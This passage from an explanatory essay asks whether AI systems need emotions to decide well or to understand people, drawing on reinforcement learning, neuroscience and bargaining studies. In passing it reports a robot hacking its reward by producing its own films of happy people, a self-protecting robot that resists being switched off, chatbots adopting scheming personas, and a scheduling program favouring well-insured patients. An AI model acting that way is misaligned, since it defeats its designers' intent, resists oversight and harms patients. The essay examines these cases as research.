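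| Relief | Positive error when an expected harm does not come | Somebody has cut off the tassels, and the error is +10 |
| Disappointment | Negative error when an expected benefit does not come | Somebody has unplugged the charger, and the error is −10 |

Some of this fits human experience well. *Optimistic Risk Perception in the Temporal Difference error* (2014) points out that an expected present gives less joy than a surprise, just as the prediction error shrinks as the learner comes to expect the reward. Relief and disappointment fit too, because both depend on what you expected and what you got.

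Fear is harder to identify in a learning machine, and the two papers define it differently. *Optimistic Risk Perception* matches fear to the value of a state, so the trained vacuum would be in a fear-like state every time it reached the doorway. Broekens treats fear as a prediction error that occurs while you imagine what might happen. Under that definition, once the vacuum's values fully account for the danger, imagining the journey produces no more errors, and so no fear. A basic temporal-difference learner can't imagine the journey anyway, because it has no model of the world.

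Broekens illustrates his version with his six-year-old son, who had fun climbing some rocks. On another occasion, the boy looked into a deep ravine while his mother held on to him. She was afraid, although the rocks were objectively more dangerous, because she could picture him slipping in a way he could not. This explains why fear can depend more on imagination than on danger. But the other version better fits the dread people can feel before a tenth round of chemotherapy, when they know exactly what is coming, so neither quantity seems to cover everything we call fear.

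Even the best match leaves out most of what happens to a frightened person. When the value of the doorway falls to −8.1, the vacuum doesn't scan the carpet more closely, store a sharper record of the spot, or drop its plan to do the kitchen next. It has no heart rate to rise, and it shows no outward sign of its state. A parent can see from a child's face how the child is coping, and Broekens considers this essential to how children learn. His definition requires emotions to be grounded in bodily sensations, so even he would not count a prediction error alone as an emotion.

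He also says that fear is how an adjustment to our expectations shows itself, and that the adjustment, not the fear, drives our behaviour. If so, a machine could make the adjustment without the fear.

Engineers can also add some of what is missing. Tiwari (2025), in *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)*, describes a learner with a "stress" signal, a running average that rises when things go unexpectedly badly and ignores pleasant surprises:

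new stress = (1 − rate) × old stress + rate × size of the negative error

High stress makes the machine learn faster, up to a fixed limit, so it can abandon habits that no longer work. A "curiosity" signal makes it act more randomly when its surroundings have become too predictable. A "confidence" signal keeps it from changing a successful policy too abruptly. These few internal states appraise how things are going and alter several processes together. That is much closer to the functional definition of emotion than a value function is, though the states mostly change learning, not attention or memory.

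Tiwari hypothesises that this learner would adapt faster than standard ones. In one proposed test, the machine balances a pole on a cart, then gravity triples and the pole's weight doubles without warning. Another test reverses which of two keys earns a reward, imitating the Wisconsin card sorting test that Elliot found easy. The idea is sensible, but faster learning is not always better. In the Iowa game, a high learning rate sent the learning program straight back to a bad deck, and a stress signal that rose after a large loss would tend to do the same.

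### LeCun's built-in costs

A value function predicts reward, but someone or something has to determine what counts as rewarding. Sutskever finds it mysterious how evolution did this. A gene could plausibly connect a pleasant smell to the brain's reward system, but people also care about their social standing, which no sensor detects. The brain has to do a lot of processing to work out what other people think, and evolution somehow made us care about the result. Sutskever considered whether evolution had singled out a particular location in the brain, but rejected the idea because children who lose half their brain still develop the usual regions in the remaining half.

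Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed simply building the basic drives in. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes six parts of his design:

- Perception estimates the current state of the world.
- A world model predicts what could happen next.
- A cost module computes the machine's "discomfort" as a single number.
- An actor looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost.
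- A short-term memory keeps track of states and their costs.
- A configurator adjusts the other parts to suit the task.

The cost module has two components, the intrinsic cost and the critic. The intrinsic cost is fixed and measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the machine. The critic learns to predict future intrinsic cost, so it is a value function with the sign reversed. When a robot is about to roll off a kerb, its intrinsic cost might be zero while its critic's prediction rises rapidly.

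LeCun's paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, suggests that the intrinsic cost might make a legged robot find it comfortable to stand up, uncomfortable to run low on power, and rewarding to be near happy people. LeCun compared pain, pleasure and hunger to the intrinsic cost, and fear and elation to the critic's predictions. He concluded that machines of this type would "inevitably possess the equivalent of emotions". In a later panel discussion, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief LeCun says next-gen AI needs emotions to set goals*, he called emotions an "inseparable component" of how future systems would have to work.

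"Inevitably" is easy to defend if any cost that guides behaviour counts as an emotion, but this is the weak reading again, and it would mean that a satnav has emotions too. The configurator is the part of LeCun's design closest to the middle reading, though he does not describe it as emotional. It can change what the machine perceives, how it models the world and how it plans all at once, as fear does in an animal. If a rising cost triggered those changes, the machine would have something like a functional emotion. But LeCun has the configurator adjust the machine to the task in hand rather than to threats, and Meta AI lists how to build and train it among the unsolved problems.

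The drives are also underspecified. In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes complains that LeCun's paper describes social drives in a few sentence fragments. He imagines engineers training a network to recognise happy people nearby and making its score part of the intrinsic cost. The machine might then learn that films of happy people satisfied the drive just as well, and start making its own films, with strange textures that earned even better scores. A parent who enjoys seeing a child happy would rarely accept a film instead. Byrnes thinks that a solution probably exists, since human brains manage it, but that nobody yet knows how to code it.

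### Rewards that depend on need

Homeostasis, the process by which living things keep temperature, blood sugar and other variables within safe limits, offers another answer to where reward comes from. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* notes that the vast majority of theories of reward learning ignore its bodily origins. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, put them into a formula:

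reward = drive before the outcome − drive after it

Drive is the distance between the body's present state and its ideal state, or set point. Suppose an animal's set point is 37 degrees, its temperature is 35, and drive is the number of degrees between them. Sunshine that warms the animal by one degree reduces drive from 2 to 1, so the animal receives a reward of 1. If the animal is already at 37 degrees, the same sunshine raises drive from 0 to 1, so the reward is −1.

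Keramati and Gutkin prefer formulas in which drive grows faster than distance, so the same thing is more rewarding when the need is greater, which explains why food is better when you are hungry. If drive is the square of the distance, warming by one degree is worth 7 to an animal that is four degrees too cold (16 − 9), but only 3 to one that is two degrees too cold (4 − 1).

On this account, caring more about the near future than the distant future helps keep animals alive, because it gives them a reason to recover quickly. Without a discount in the formula, an animal that got five degrees too cold and later recovered would lose 5 and gain 5, for a total reward of zero, however long it stayed cold. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the total is −0.5 if it recovers at the next step and about −3.3 if it takes ten. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with any such discount, the behaviour that earns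 the most discounted reward also keeps the body closest to its set point over time.

The theory also accounts for some bodily anticipation, which the vacuum lacked. In one experiment the paper describes, researchers gave animals a signal before each daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop was large on the first day and gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the researchers gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. Simulated animals that used the reward formula learned to do the same.

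A robot could use the formula with battery charge and motor temperature in place of blood sugar. Its charger would become more valuable to it as its battery ran down, so its priorities would change. This is useful and goes a step beyond a fixed reward. But Adolphs does not count hunger as an emotion, and a low battery would fail his test for the same reason.

Damasio thinks homeostasis can take robots much further. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* reports a 2019 proposal by Kingson Man and Damasio to make robots vulnerable. A metal robot that people keep charged and repaired has no need to protect itself. Man and Damasio would build one from soft materials full of sensors, so that it could detect a cut in its skin, and use deep learning to connect events outside the robot with their effects inside it. The robot would then have what they call an artificial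 equivalent of feeling. They suspect it would find creative ways to protect itself and discover its own goals in the process. They also suggest that advanced thought grew out of the problem of staying alive, so a robot concerned for its own survival might eventually become more generally intelligent.

This proposal makes several separate claims. A robot with something to lose would plausibly learn to look after itself, but softness hardly seems necessary for that. *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes iCub robots with battery sensors that became more cautious and cut back on some activities as their power ran low, although no programmer had labelled anything as anxiety. The claim that vulnerability leads to general intelligence is much weaker, since almost every animal has had to regulate its body and avoid injury, and very few have developed general intelligence.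 The proposal also doesn't establish that the robot would feel anything rather than just monitor its condition. Whether people should want a robot to protect itself is a further question, which matters most when they try to switch it off.

### Emotional tags on memories

The vacuum needed three runs before the doorway looked bad. People sometimes need only one bad experience, and they remember the occasion itself. Borotschnig (2025), in *Emotions in Artificial Intelligence*, sketches a machine that stores an emotional tag with each memory, in the form of a short list of numbers. Suppose a delivery robot once went through a garden gate and a dog knocked it over. When it reaches another gate, it would do the following:

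1. It checks its needs. Its battery is half full and it is ten minutes late, which produces a mild urge to hurry.
2. It searches its memory for similar situations and finds the garden with the dog.
3. It retrieves the tag on that memory, which is strongly negative, and combines it with the urge to hurry.
4. The combined state suggests some actions, such as ringing the bell or leaving the parcel outside.
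5. If there is time, a slower planning process compares them.
6. Afterwards the robot tags the new memory according to how things went.

This design follows Damasio's theory but uses a database in place of the body. Borotschnig argues that tags would let a machine act sensibly without predicting everything that could happen, and he stresses that the design is too simple to feel anything. He presents it as a thought experiment and warns that the benefits are not guaranteed, because impulsive reactions could make a robot less reliable in hostile or fast-changing surroundings.

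Ransom's objection to de Sousa also applies to the second step. The robot has to recognise that one gate resembles another in the way that matters, not just in colour. If it judges similarity badly, its tags will make it fear gates because of their colour. So the search requires most of the intelligence, and the tag helps only after the search has succeeded.

### What emotion-like parts have improved

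Researchers have compared some machines with and without emotion-like parts. Li and colleagues report the following results:

| Added part | Test | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory that groups events by emotion | Recognising emotions, EmotiW data | 46.1% | 51.1% |
| Memory that groups events by emotion | Recognising emotions, KT data | 80.0% | 89.3% |
| Emotion-weighted recall for a language model | Playing a character with the right personality type | 37.5% | 50.0% |

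These improvements are real, but the tasks are about emotion. Organising memories by emotion predictably helps a machine recognise emotions, but that is little evidence that the machine would choose a better business partner. We also can't tell in any of these cases whether the emotional content helped or whether any equally good extra information would have done as well.

Results closer to decision-making are thinner. *Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence* (2025), a survey, reports that a regret-like signal helped route-planning machines learn more efficiently by controlling how often they tried something new. Li and colleagues also mention a robot whose simulated emotional state significantly changed its speed and how long it took to finish, but this doesn't show that the state improved its performance. In another experiment, a robot that apologised and displayed emotion while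 helping people to assemble things was more likeable than a neutral version, but the work took significantly longer. That robot only displayed emotions, so the result is evidence against emotional displays when time is short, but not evidence about the effects of internal states.

### Exploring without curiosity

Several of these designs include curiosity, because a machine that only does what has worked before may never find anything better. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the 2025 online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a machine doesn't need a drive for this, since a planner can seek out information because it is useful.

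This is usually called the value of information. Suppose a courier robot can take a route that always takes 10 minutes, or a short cut that takes 4 minutes if a gate is open and 20 if it is shut. The gate is equally likely to be open or shut, so the short cut takes 12 minutes on average, and the robot should take the reliable route. But if it can spend a minute checking a camera first, it can take the short cut when the gate is open and the reliable route when it is shut. That averages 7 minutes, or 8 with the check. Checking therefore saves two minutes on average, and the robot can work this out without feeling curious about the gate.

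Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a machine could decide what to investigate without feeling curious, even though nobody can calculate the value of a discovery they can't foresee. In their example, a curious person might dig in an odd patch of dirt for no particular reason and find treasure. A machine could instead study past cases in which idle investigation proved useful, and adopt a policy. It might always look into strange squawking from the bathroom, but dig up odd patches of dirt only when digging takes little effort. It would then refine the policy as it learned which investigations tended to be useful. People's curiosity seems far from ideal in any case, since for centuries they found an angry Thor a satisfying explanation of lightning, and many students find the correct one dull.

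They treat boredom the same way. A machine that wanted only to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake might spend a million years trying every plausible recipe, then eat the best one for ever. We would find this unbearable, but the machine would not have overlooked anything. They also point out that the chess program Stockfish plays better than any human without being happy when it wins, and that a machine can respond to failure by changing its predictions, without feeling pain.

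Calculated exploration can work better than a drive to seek surprises. Tiwari notes that a machine that only seeks surprises may stop in front of a television showing static, because static is always new. A planner would calculate that it had nothing to gain from watching.

Still, Yudkowsky and Soares mostly have in mind a machine that is already very intelligent. The courier robot had the odds and the travel times. A machine at the start of its training has no such information and cannot tell which information will be useful, so a crude drive to seek novelty may be the only thing that gets it to explore. Byrnes thinks LeCun's type of machine may not work at all without curiosity. These views are compatible, since a machine might need the drive while it is learning and discard it later, as Yudkowsky and Soares allow. They also accept that training might leave an AI with some instincts of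 its own about what to investigate. Their argument shows that a capable mind could explore without human-like curiosity, but not that the AIs people build will do so.

### Machines that get on with the job

For decades, game-playing programs have refuted the claim in Marsh's essay that choosing requires feeling, because they always choose a move without needing to want anything in Marsh's sense. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) describes how these programs work. One network suggests promising moves and another scores the resulting positions. After the game, the program works backwards from the result to correct scores that were too high or too low.

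A defender could say that a chess program has one goal and a short list of legal moves, while life is more like running an office. The Remote Labor Index, a better test of that kind of work, gives AI agents freelance projects that clients once paid for and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that its model Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 per cent, and Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on about 21 per cent each.

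An agent has to make many small choices to finish a project like this, including some that resemble Elliot's question of whether to sort documents by date or by size. According to Anthropic's figures, the best agent now makes these choices well enough to match a professional on about two projects in five. Like the patients who sat still until somebody spoke to them, these agents need someone to give them the project, but they can then work for hours without further prompting.

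The failures are harder to interpret, because we can't tell from a score whether a model lacked a skill or judged badly. In Anthropic's results, Fable 5.2 still fell short on more than half the projects. In 2025, Sutskever described a failure that does look like poor judgement. A model fixed one bug and introduced a second, then fixed the second and brought back the first, apologising each time. A person would have become frustrated and tried something else. Frustration would have helped the model, but so would a rule to change approach after the same bug came back twice. Such a rule would be much like the "discouragement" that Simon described without calling it an emotion.

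So unless these agents have human feelings, which few people believe, they refute the claim that a machine without such feelings will be inert. They do not refute the middle reading, because they may have functional emotions. Sutskever described the text that language models learn from as "the whole world as projected by people onto text". That text is full of people who panic, lose heart, get bored and change their minds, and a model that learns to predict what they write may pick up states that work in similar ways. Sutskever thought a model might even acquire its equivalent of our emotional value function this way, though he was not sure. Developers then train many models further on human judgements of which answers are better, which brings in more of our preferences. Anthropic has found directions in Claude's internal activity, called emotion vectors, that correspond to concepts such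 as "desperate".

AlphaZero is a much cleaner case because it learned from its own games rather than human ones, but it could only play board games. A proper test of the middle reading would need a machine as versatile as Claude that had learned without human examples. That would be difficult to arrange, because a freelance project succeeds when people judge the result to be good, and it is hard to see how a machine could learn what people think is good without learning from people.

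## Emotions and understanding other people

The claim that a robot would need emotions to understand people covers three different abilities: recognising what others feel, caring about it, and winning their trust. A con man who telephones a lonely widower may hear when the widower is sad, flattered or getting suspicious, and sound so kind that the widower hands over his savings, without caring what happens to him.

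Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is knowing what another person feels, from affective empathy, which is being moved by it. Con men have plenty of cognitive empathy and little or no affective empathy. Trust depends on what other people can find out about you. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that emotions help people earn trust because they are hard to fake. Most people cannot fake them for long, although con men manage to.

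### Two theories of mind-reading

Suppose a colleague comes out of the manager's office with wide eyes and a tight voice. According to simulation theory, you work out what she feels by using your own emotions as a model of hers. Seeing her face, or imagining yourself in her place, makes you feel a faint fear. You recognise that fear and conclude that she is afraid. A robot without fear could not work out what she feels in this way.

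The rival view is that you apply things you have learned. Wide eyes and a tight voice usually mean fear, people who have just seen the manager may have lost their jobs, and people who lose their jobs worry about the rent. Philosophers call this the "theory theory", because it treats our everyday knowledge of people as a rough theory of how they work. A robot could learn these things much as it learns that ice is slippery.

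People probably recognise other people's emotions both by drawing on their own and by using what they know. A midwife who has never had a child can still tell when a labour is going badly. But the two theories lead to different predictions about people who have lost an emotion. If you need your own fear to recognise other people's, someone without fear should be bad at recognising it, whereas if you use knowledge, losing your fear should not matter much.

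### SM and frightened faces

SM, the woman with no amygdala and little fear of snakes or muggers, could not recognise fear in photographs of faces, though she could recognise other basic emotions. This once looked like excellent evidence for simulation. According to *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions*, cases like hers led some researchers to propose that the brain simulates other people's fear in the amygdala.

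Adolphs and colleagues (2005), in *A mechanism for impaired fear recognition after amygdala damage*, found that SM had trouble recognizing fear because she made little use of the eyes in a face. They compared SM, who was then 38, with 30 women of about the same age. Part of their method, described in the University of Glasgow's *A sight for frightened eyes* (2005), was to show random samples of a face and work out which parts people relied on. When SM looked freely at a face, her gaze did not settle on the eyes. She neglected the eyes in every expression, but they matter most for fear, so fear was the emotion she missed. When the researchers told her to look at the eyes, her recognition of fear became "entirely normal".

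She needed telling each time, though. Without explicit reminders, she went back to ignoring the eyes.

So SM had what she needed to identify fear, but nothing drew her attention to the right place. Directing attention is part of what emotion does in the functional sense, but simulation theory gives emotion a different role. SM panicked when she breathed carbon dioxide, so a defender of the theory could argue that she may have enough fear left to simulate with. If so, the simulation does not depend on the amygdala. *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* also reports that about half of the described patients with amygdala damage recognise fear normally. The Martinos Center's *It's all in the eyes* adds that SM later had trouble with other wide-eyed expressions, and only in some contexts, which is odd if her problem is specifically with fear.

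SM needed a reminder to look at people's eyes, and an engineer can easily program a robot to check the eyes of every face it sees. It is harder to make a robot look in the right place when nobody knows in advance where that is. A friend may show that she is unhappy by pausing before she answers, or by no longer complaining about her boss.

### Knowing without caring

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include callousness, a lack of guilt and, often, charm. Psychologists treat it as the closest human case of understanding other people without caring about them. Blair and colleagues (1996) gave prisoners with psychopathy stories in which characters lied, joked or bluffed, and asked why the characters had said what they did. The prisoners with psychopathy explained this about as well as other prisoners did.

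Their insight is not perfect, however. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* reviews evidence that people with psychopathy respond less to threats and are worse at recognising fear in other people's faces, bodies and voices. *Psychopathic traits are associated with reduced attention to the eyes* found that ordinary men with more psychopathic traits looked less at the eyes of emotional faces, a pattern like SM's.

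Meffert and colleagues (2013) scanned the brains of 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 other men while they watched films of hands stroking, hitting or pushing away other hands. The offenders showed less activity in areas that respond when a person is touched or hurt. But when the researchers asked everyone to try to feel with the people in the films, most of the difference disappeared. People with psychopathy may therefore be able to share others' feelings but tend not to unless prompted, although a brain scan cannot show whether the offenders cared any more about the people in the films.

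People with vmPFC damage show a similar split. *Economic Games Quantify Diminished Sense of Guilt in Patients* describes six of them who played games in which they could share money or keep it. The researchers fitted their choices to a formula of this kind:

satisfaction = own money − envy × (how far the other person is ahead) − guilt × (how far you are ahead)

Envy and guilt are each measured by a number that differs from person to person. Someone whose guilt is zero does not mind having £9 when another person has £1. The patients gave away less than healthy people and were less trustworthy. Their estimated guilt was unusually low, but they had normal expectations about what other people would do.

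Even so, vmPFC damage seems to affect how patients use what they know about other minds. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review, reports that these patients judge actions mainly by their results and neglect the intention. By that standard, a man who tries to poison his business partner but gets the dose wrong has done little wrong.

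### Sacrificing one person to save five

The best-known experiment on emotion and moral judgement also tested vmPFC patients. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) gave 50 short scenarios to six of these patients, 12 people with other brain damage and 12 healthy people. All six vmPFC patients had weak skin responses to disturbing pictures, and five had severely reduced empathy, embarrassment and guilt.

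The patients answered much as everyone else did when a scenario had nothing to do with morality or was an "impersonal" dilemma, such as diverting a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. They differed on 21 "personal" dilemmas, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. Their odds of saying yes to such an act were 2.8 times those of the healthy group.

The researchers then sorted the personal dilemmas by how much people disagreed about them. In eight, virtually everyone in the comparison groups gave the same answer. For example, none of the patients or comparison participants approved of abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of looking after it. Opinions differed on the other 13, such as whether to smother your baby to save several people. The patients' odds of saying yes to these were 4.7 times those of the healthy group, and a larger share of the patients approved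 in each of the 13.

If emotions merely followed moral judgements, losing them should not have changed the patients' answers, so Koenigs and colleagues concluded that emotion helps produce some of these judgements. That is a strong conclusion to draw from only six patients whose damage affected more than emotion, but studies of other groups are consistent with it. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists further studies in which people with damaged or degenerating frontal lobes were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several.

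The eight easy dilemmas matter just as much for robots. Ordinary people rated them as no less emotional than the hard ones, yet the patients gave the usual answers without much emotion. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on explicit rules, such as "don't harm people" and "save as many as you can". Those rules lead to the same answer about the abandoned baby but conflict over the smothered one. A machine given the same rules could presumably do as well in the easy cases. Where the rules conflict, it isn't clear that the patients were wrong, since many philosophers would give the same answers. Even Damasio, one of the study's authors, told Science News, in *Feeling Right from Wrong*, that people can judge dilemmas "on the basis of reason alone, of emotion alone, or of a mixture".

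### Turning down money

These results make vmPFC patients look like cold calculators. A bargaining game called the ultimatum game makes them look like the opposite.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money. If the other player accepts, both get their shares. If not, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. According to *A review of neuroeconomic gameplay in psychiatric disorders*, people usually offer between 30 and 50 per cent of the sum, and tend to refuse offers below about 30 per cent.

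In *Irrational economic decision-making after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, Koenigs and Tranel (2007) had vmPFC patients respond to offers from 22 proposers, each splitting $10. The patients refused offers of $3, $2 and $1 more often than the comparison groups did. Koenigs and Tranel took this as a failure to regulate emotion. Koenigs and colleagues later described the patients as having too little compassion for people in stories but too much anger when provoked. That anger sounds like Elliot's brief flares of temper.

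Moretti, Dragone and di Pellegrino, in *Reward and Social Valuation Deficits Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Damage*, doubted that anger was the reason. They had seven vmPFC patients, six people with other brain damage and 14 healthy people respond to splits of €10 in three versions of the game:

- In the standard version, the offer from a human proposer appeared on a screen and the money came later.
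- In the cash version, the proposer also handed over an envelope containing the money on offer.
- In the computer version, a computer made the offers at random.

In the standard version, the patients refused far more unfair offers than the other players did, but when the cash was in front of them, they accepted about as many as everyone else. They did not report feeling angrier than the other players. Healthy people sweated more after unfair offers than after fair ones, but the five patients whose sweating the researchers measured did not. Healthy players refused bad offers from a computer less often than bad offers from a person, while the patients refused both equally often. Moretti and colleagues concluded that money hardly tempted the patients when they could not see it and would not get it until later.

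Their evidence is more direct than Koenigs and Tranel's, but it does not quite rule anger out. Whether you accept €2 from someone who has insulted you depends on how angry you are and how much you want the money. Putting the coins in your hand could change your decision even if you stayed just as angry.

On either account, the patients were not calculating coldly, since refusing an offer earned them nothing. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that the moral dilemmas were hypothetical while the bargaining involved real money, which is another reason not to attribute both sets of results simply to lost emotion. Because the dilemmas were hypothetical, nobody knows what the patients would do on an actual bridge.

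### Why a known temper gets better offers

Frank argues that being the sort of person who refuses bad offers can be an advantage, provided other people know it, even though refusing looks foolish once the offer has been made.

Suppose two players respond to proposed splits of £10 in whole pounds. One, a calculator, has zero envy and zero guilt in the formula above. The other, a hothead, has an envy of 1. If a proposer offers the hothead £3 and keeps £7, the hothead's satisfaction from accepting is 3 − 1 × 4, or −1. Refusing gives 0, so the hothead refuses. An offer of £4 gives 4 − 1 × 2, or 2, so the hothead accepts.

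A proposer who knows this and wants to keep as much money as possible offers the hothead £4 and the calculator £1. The hothead gets four times as much without having to refuse an offer.

The calculator could also announce that it will refuse less than £4. But once the proposer offers £1, refusing costs the calculator £1 and gains it nothing, so the proposer has no reason to believe the announcement. The hothead's threat works because the hothead would carry it out at a loss.

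Guilt can be profitable in a similar way. Suppose an investor can keep £10 or give it to an agent who will turn it into £30 and then either return half or keep everything. A purely calculating agent would keep the £30. The investor knows this, so she does not invest, and the agent gets nothing. Now suppose the agent would feel enough guilt to take away 60% of the value of keeping everything. The £30 would be worth only £12 to the agent, less than the £15 from sharing equally, so the investor can safely invest.

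| Game | Agent known to recalculate each time | Agent known for temper or guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting £10 | Gets £1 | Gets £4 |
| Investing £10 | Gets nothing; investor keeps £10 | Gets £15; so does the investor |

Both games depend on the other player knowing what the agent is like. Frank thought that faces, voices and blushes reveal this. In a later experiment, Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) let strangers talk for half an hour before playing a one-off game in which each could cooperate or cheat. The players predicted each other's choices better than chance.

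If nobody can see your temper, it only costs you money. *Cognitive Control and Individual Differences in Economic Ultimatum Decision-Making* found that people with more self-control accepted unequal splits more often, so they would end up with the most money. This doesn't count against Frank, because proposers in such experiments normally know nothing about the responder, so refusing cannot earn anyone a better offer.

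Tempers also go wrong when they meet. If two people each insist on £6 out of £10, neither gets anything.

### Committing by code or contract

A machine can make a believable threat or promise without having a temper. Its owner could sign a contract to pay £5 to charity whenever the machine accepts less than £4. Accepting £3 would then mean a net loss of £2, so the machine would refuse, and any proposer who had read the contract would know that.

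The machine could instead let people read its code. A proposer can't directly check whether someone's temper is real, but could read a program and see that it refuses any offer under £4. Tennenholtz (2004) worked out how programs that can read one another could cooperate even in a one-off game. For example, a program might cooperate only if the other program's text is identical to its own. Neither side could then gain by swapping in a program that cheats, because the texts would no longer match and the other program would not cooperate.

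The proposer has to be sure that the published code is the code that is running, that the owner cannot change it halfway through, and that it is simple enough to understand. A large language model is far from simple enough, since it consists of billions of numbers and nobody can tell from them what it will do. It would make more sense to put the commitment in a small separate program that holds the money.

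A purely calculating agent may not need a commitment if it expects to bargain again. A shopping agent that makes a thousand deals a day, all on public record, might lose £1 by refusing a bad offer but gain £3 on each of the next thousand deals. Frank's argument therefore matters mainly for one-off encounters and for the last deal in a series.

Emotion has one advantage over a contract. A contract covers only what its drafters anticipated, while an angry person will retaliate against insults nobody listed, and a guilty person will feel bad about a betrayal the contract happened to permit. Engineers could copy this breadth by giving a machine general weights for envy and guilt, but they would then have to convince other people that the machine really had them.

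### How language models score on tests

If recognising emotions requires having them, machines without emotions should do badly on tests of emotional understanding. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five such tests to six language models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. The researchers compared the models' scores with those of people who took the tests when psychologists first developed them.

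| What the test asks | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| What a character in a short story most likely feels | 78% | 60% |
| Which two emotions a character in a longer story feels | 85% | 67% |
| What a character should do about an upsetting situation | 78% | 52% |
| What you would think if you were upset at work | 86% | 56% |
| What you would do about a colleague's or client's emotion | 75% | 45% |

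In one easy question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and you choose whether Alfonso feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. In a harder one, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before you have a meeting. You choose among five responses, from hearing him out and arriving late to telling him that your meeting is extremely important.

The models might have seen some of the questions during training, since three of the tests are available online. But their lead was just as large on the test about being upset at work, whose questions are under copyright, so memorised answers probably do not explain the whole lead. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of all five tests. The 467 people who took both old and new versions found them equally difficult overall, and raters judged most of the new scenarios not to be close copies of old ones.

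These scores measure knowledge about emotions as psychologists understand them. The right answers came from experts or psychological theories, so people who disagree with the theories lose points. The test about being upset at work is supposed to show how well someone regulates their emotions. A person who knows that brooding is unhelpful may brood anyway, but a model can answer correctly just by knowing which thoughts are helpful.

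The tests also state the emotional clues in words. In one story, Rachel's heart beats faster, she closes her eyes, and she wishes the concert could last for ever. SM's difficulty was finding the clues in a face, which a written story doesn't require. Schlegel and colleagues say that other software now recognises emotion from video, sound and text about as accurately as people do.

Theory-of-mind tests measure how well someone can work out what other people know or believe. In the classic one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. The correct answer is that Sally will look for it in the basket, where she thinks it is. Kosinski (2024) found that GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of a set of such problems, about as many as six-year-olds do, and that older models did much worse.

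Small changes to a story could make the earlier models fail. Ullman (2023) rewrote a story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" to make the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 still answered that the person looking at it would believe it held chocolate. In *SimpleToM* (2024), Gu and colleagues described a shopper picking up a closed tin of crisps that had gone mouldy. Most models correctly said that she did not know about the mould, but they often failed to predict that she would buy the crisps.

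These models are all at least two years old, and current ones are far more capable, so the older models' mistakes are a poor guide to what machines can do now. Schlegel and colleagues note that the tests are mostly Western and also tidy, whereas real conversations are often ambiguous and depend on what you already know about the person.

The results are strong evidence that a machine can have a great deal of cognitive empathy without a human body or childhood. They do not show that it can have this empathy without emotion-like states, which these models may have copied from human writing.

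### Is an unfeeling machine a sociopath?

Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), including Damasio and Kingson Man, think that understanding other people's emotions is dangerous on its own. They argue in *Science Robotics* that work on artificial empathy has concentrated on getting machines to recognise emotions and perform suitable responses, which a human sociopath can also do. They conclude that we need to make robots vulnerable, like the soft robots Man and Damasio proposed, and give them full empathy, including the affective kind.

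Crable warns in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* that a program that schedules operations might start to favour patients whose insurance pays more over sicker patients. Nobody can list every such decision in advance and forbid it, so Damasio wants the machine to act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

Crable also describes experiments by the psychologist Roshni Lulla, who found it easy to get chatbots to take on psychopathic, narcissistic or scheming personalities. They often went further than she had asked, but when she prompted them to be especially kind, they became only neutral. These results are worrying, but they don't show that the chatbots were already psychopathic, since an actor with normal empathy can also play a psychopath.

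The comparison with sociopaths also overlooks a difference in motive. A sociopath wants money, status or excitement and does not care enough about other people to hold back, whereas a scheduling program has no use for money. If it favours well-insured patients, that is probably because somebody told it to maximise revenue or because it learned from a hospital that already favoured them.

Vulnerability is also not enough to produce empathy. Psychopaths can be injured like anyone else, but that does not make them care about other people. They lack the connection between someone else's pain and their own. Damasio's proposal depends almost entirely on that connection, and making the robot easy to damage would not create it.

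Even if engineers did build the connection, the resulting empathy might not improve a robot's decisions. In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom argues that affective empathy is a bad guide to what we should do because it favours people who are close, appealing or like us. Batson and colleagues (1995) told students about Sheri, a seriously ill ten-year-old on a charity's waiting list, and let them move her ahead of other children who needed the help more. About a third of the students who had been asked to stay objective moved her up, compared with nearly three quarters of those who had tried to imagine how she felt. A hospital would not want its scheduling program to move a patient ahead of others with greater need because it had talked to that patient most recently.

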